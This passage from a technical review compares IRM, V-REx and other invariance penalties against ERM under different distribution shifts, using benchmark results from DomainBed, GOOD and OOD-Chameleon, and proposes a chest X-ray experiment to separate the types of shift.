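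Three repeats are also too few for a reliable error bar. If errors are normally distributed, an algorithm exactly as good as ERM would score 0 on a given dataset only about 45% of the time. Its total over four datasets would lie between −2 and +2 about 90% of the time, and 13 of the 15 algorithms have diversity-shift totals in that range. Ye and colleagues warn that the score does not show that one algorithm is definitely better than another.

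They also ran three algorithms on ImageNet-V2, where they had estimated mostly correlation shift. Although these algorithms had matched or beaten ERM's diversity-shift score, all three did worse than ERM on ImageNet-V2, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. This suggests that rankings depend on the dataset, but none of the three was designed for correlation shift, and the estimate for ImageNet-V2 is doubtful.

### New features and new mixtures of old ones

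V-REx's results under diversity shift seem to conflict with *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which lists robustness to covariate shift as an advantage of V-REx over IRM. On these four datasets, V-REx averaged 70.0% and IRM averaged 70.3%. V-REx trails ERM by half a point, almost entirely because of Terra Incognita, where the difference is less than two standard errors. The results therefore show no benefit from V-REx, but no clear harm either.

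The argument for V-REx does not cover features that are missing from the training data. An input with probability zero in every training environment also has probability zero in every weighted combination of them, even if some weights are negative. A model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons therefore gets no protection on sketches. PACS tests this kind of change, and Terra Incognita, which tests models on new camera locations, is similar.

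V-REx scored 63.5% on OfficeHome against 63.3% for ERM, even though OfficeHome's environments share most of their features, so unseen features are not the whole explanation. The main argument for V-REx under covariate shift applies to models with too little capacity or data to fit rare inputs, and a pretrained network on OfficeHome may not be such a model. However, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that P(X) can matter for large models too, citing an experiment in which group DRO improved accuracy on rare groups although the network fitted its training data perfectly.

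A better test of this argument would change the mixture of familiar inputs without adding new ones. Jiang and Teney (2024) came close to this in *OOD-Chameleon* by resampling CelebA and other datasets to control separately how often an attribute agrees with the label, how common each label is, and how common the attribute is. In one task, the label is whether a person's mouth is slightly open and the attribute is whether the person wears lipstick. The test set contains every combination of label and attribute equally often.

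They then trained a small network, the selector, to predict from a dataset's properties which of five methods would work best. The methods were ERM, group DRO, two ways of resampling the groups, and logit adjustment, which requires a larger margin on rare groups. They trained the selector on 80% of the 720 CelebA tasks and tested it on the rest and on 129 MetaShift tasks involving cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. The table gives the average error on the worst group, in percent. CLIP is a large model pretrained on images and captions from the web.

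| Method | CelebA, ResNet-18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet-18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 49.1 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| Group DRO | 52.5 | 45.7 | 45.0 | 33.4 |
| Logit adjustment | 53.1 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Undersampling common groups | 49.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 |
| Method chosen by the selector | 47.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 | 27.2 |
| Best method for each task | 44.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 24.5 |

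Matching the method to the dataset gains 0.8 to 2.3 points here over the best single method, while replacing ERM with that single method gains 7 to 8 points. The bottom row overstates what perfect matching could achieve, because it uses the result of whichever method happened to do best in each case.

The selector's rules also depended on the severity of the shift and the amount of data. They favoured ERM or oversampling for mild shifts, undersampling for severe shifts with enough data, and logit adjustment for severe shifts with little data. These results don't carry over directly to IRM or V-REx, which Jiang and Teney did not test. The methods they tested also use a label for the suspect attribute, whereas the penalties use the environment each example came from instead.

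*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) provides further evidence for matching. Zuo and Wang use summaries of each new environment's unlabelled inputs to choose which input variables to predict from, since different shifts can change those inputs in different ways. In simulations and two applications, this predicted better than any fixed choice they tried, including causal and invariant variables. But like the environment summaries discussed earlier, the method needs inputs from the new environment.

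### DomainBed and large pretrained models

Doubts about the practical value of these penalties go back to DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020. They compared 14 algorithms on it, and no method reliably beat ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the following accuracies for V-REx on the four cheapest datasets, with settings chosen on the training environments:

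| Algorithm | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

VLCS combines four older collections of photographs. The Colored MNIST scores are averages over tests on each of its three environments in turn. A model that uses colour does well in two of them and very badly in the third, so the 52% does not mean the models were guessing.

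Newer comparisons start from much larger models. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), IRM reached 75.8% and MMD 74.6% on five standard image datasets with CLIP as the base model. Three newer methods for adapting such models reached 78.5% to 78.8%. The older penalties are no longer competitive with the best methods, but this gap does not show whether they improve on plain fine-tuning.

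Pretraining also changes what these benchmarks measure. A model trained on images from across the web has probably seen sketches and cartoons, so a style missing from the fine-tuning data may not be new to it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises tests of these models. It also argues that naively forcing a pretrained model to be invariant could make it forget useful features. It proposes training the model to recognize domains while keeping its classifier independent of them.

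### Graphs and mechanics

Outside photographs, Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, compared the two types of shift most directly. Their data are graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds or papers linked by citations. For each of 17 combinations of a dataset and a property, such as the size of a molecule, they made two splits. In the covariate split, the test graphs have values of the property that do not occur in training. In the concept split, the property's correlation with the label changes. Counting their results gives this comparison with ERM:

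| Method | Covariate splits: better / equal / worse | Concept splits: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 9 / 2 / 6 | 12 / 1 / 4 |
| IRM | 5 / 1 / 11 | 8 / 1 / 8 |

IRM and V-REx both do somewhat better under concept shift, as theory would suggest for IRM, but most differences are tiny. On the concept splits scored as percentages, V-REx's largest gain over ERM is 0.7 points and its largest loss is 3.0. IRM gains 5.0 points on one text dataset and loses 3.4 on one set of molecules. Gui and colleagues single out V-REx's performance under covariate shift in whole-graph tasks because it had the best score of all the methods on several of those splits. It beat ERM on five of these ten covariate splits and seven of the ten concept splits.

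The concept splits are also milder than the name suggests. Gui and colleagues assume that part of each graph fully determines its label, so the relationship between the whole graph and the label stays the same, and only the relationship between the chosen property and the label changes. They also gave the training environments similar correlations between the property and the label, to make the test environment differ sharply from all of them. The penalties therefore have little variation to use, as in NICO.

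Niv and Rabin (2025) found in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* that the choice of network can matter more than the choice of training algorithm. Under covariate shift, networks that combine local message passing with attention over the whole graph generally did better than networks that use message passing alone, even without a special training method.

The penalties made a much larger difference in the stretched-block tasks of Yuan and colleagues, where the stiff part of the block is shaped like a digit. The table gives the root-mean-square error of a convolutional network in some of their tests. It shows only the best of three penalties in each test, so it slightly overstates their benefit.

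| Change in the test environment | ERM | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, digit 75 times as stiff | 22.5 | 8.8 (V-REx) |
| Covariate shift, digit 50 times as stiff | 35.8 | 7.9 (V-REx) |
| Mechanism shift, digit 25 times as stiff | 42.9 | 7.7 (V-REx) |
| Mechanism shift, digit 10 times as stiff | 31.2 | 10.6 (V-REx) |
| Sampling bias removed | 13.2 | 11.7 (IGA) |

In training, the digit is at least 90 times as stiff as its surroundings and hardly deforms. Yuan and colleagues call it a mechanism shift when the digit is soft enough to deform too. For the sampling-bias task, they selected training examples so that total stiffness correlated with energy.

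The penalties helped least in the task with a spurious correlation, the problem that motivated them. The same simulation always computes the energy from the stiffness map, so the label rule never changes and all three tasks are covariate shift in the strict sense. The large gains occur where the inputs lie outside the training range.

Ordinary regularization may explain part of these gains. A simpler, fully connected network trained with ERM overfitted badly, with an error of 2.0 on its training data and 20.9 on validation data from the same environments. IRM reduced the validation error to 16.5. Because the environments were the same, this improvement can't come from coping with a shift. Yuan and colleagues compared the penalties only with ERM, not with an ordinary regularizer such as weight decay, so we can't tell how much of the gain requires environment labels.

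### The effect of validation data

Every result above depends on the choice of settings, especially the penalty weight. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose them using validation data from the test environment. For NICO and Camelyon17, they used a separate environment that matches neither the training nor the test data. Only PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita had settings chosen on the training environments, which is the realistic case when no other labelled data are available.

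On Colored MNIST, this choice determines the result. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does (85% against 75%), so validation on the training environments rules out any penalty strong enough to stop the model from using colour. Ye and colleagues give the same reason for not using this kind of validation under correlation shift. V-REx and IRM reach 56.3% and 60.2% in their results when the penalty weight is chosen with access to the test environment.

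Validating on a held-out training environment does not solve the problem here. With two training environments, holding one out leaves only one for training, so there are no differences between environments to penalize. Colour also predicts 80% or 90% of the labels in the held-out environment. With more environments, this kind of validation becomes usable, but it favours the right predictor only if the shortcut fails in some of them.

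Validation on the training environments may also hide differences between methods. Ye and colleagues drew the penalty weights for V-REx and IRM from 0.1 to 100,000. If a strong penalty lowers accuracy on the training environments, the search will tend to pick a weak one, which makes the method almost the same as ERM. This could explain the near ties on PACS and OfficeHome, even if strong penalties would have changed test accuracy considerably. Fishr's lead over ERM in DomainBed was larger when its developers chose settings on test data.

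Yuan and colleagues avoided this by discarding any penalty weight too small to change the course of training, regardless of its validation error. Their rule uses no test data, but it assumes that a penalty is worth having.

The choice of validation data can matter more than the choice of method. On Gui and colleagues' concept split by molecule size, ERM scored 44.8 when the validation data resembled the training data and 63.3 when it came from a shifted environment. With the shifted validation data, ERM and V-REx differed by 3.0 points.

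A shifted validation set gives the researcher labelled examples in which the shortcut is weaker or absent, which is the information the penalties are supposed to replace. Jiang and Teney point out that anyone with such examples could simply train on them, so they used the same settings in every run and did not search for better ones. This treats the methods alike, but it could disadvantage one that depends heavily on a well-chosen penalty weight.

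### An experiment that would separate the shifts

A decisive experiment would change one kind of shift at a time within a single realistic dataset. The image must not fully determine the label, or changing a correlation would leave P(Y|X) almost the same, as in NICO. Chest X-rays labelled by a later laboratory test would be suitable if the records name the scanner and the scanner leaves a visible mark. Researchers would first balance the pool so that disease is equally common for every scanner, then sample at least six training environments and a test environment for each condition:

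1. **New mixture:** every scanner appears in training, but a rare one becomes common in the test.
2. **New feature:** the test images come from a scanner that is absent from training.
3. **Changed relation:** the scanner predicts disease to varying degrees in training, and the link reverses in the test.
4. **Changed difficulty:** the share of images that are hard to diagnose varies, while the label rule stays the same.

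A further condition with no shift would show how much each penalty reduces performance when there is no shift to correct for. All conditions should have the same number of images, and the size of the shift should vary, since different methods may work best under mild and severe shifts.

In theory, ERM with enough data should handle a new mixture without a penalty. IRM and mean-gradient matching should improve on ERM mainly when the relation changes. V-REx should also improve on ERM there, but both it and Fishr should lose accuracy when difficulty varies. A bottleneck, if it helps at all, should help with a new scanner. The results support matching penalties to shifts if each penalty's advantage over ERM is larger under the shift it assumes than under the others.

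Every method, including ERM, should get the same number of random hyperparameter settings. Researchers would choose among them by holding out each training environment in turn, and would look at the test data only after fixing every choice. Weight decay, tuned with the same effort, would be one control to help explain any gain. Another would be to run each penalty with examples assigned to environments at random, because a gain that survives random assignment cannot come from real differences between environments.

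Three repeats would not be enough. ERM's standard error of 1.6 points on NICO implies that single searches have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Detecting a two-point difference between two methods with 80% power would take about 30 searches per method, and detecting a one-point difference would take about 120. Using the same samples for every method could reduce these numbers. Repeating the experiment with a large pretrained model would also be worthwhile, as long as its pretraining data exclude the scanner held out for the test.

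After the main analysis, the researchers could check which settings would have done best on the test data. If V-REx beats ERM under a changed relation only with those settings, the problem is tuning. If it fails even then, either the training environments differ too little or training does not find the predictor described in the theory. More varied environments would help distinguish between these two explanations.
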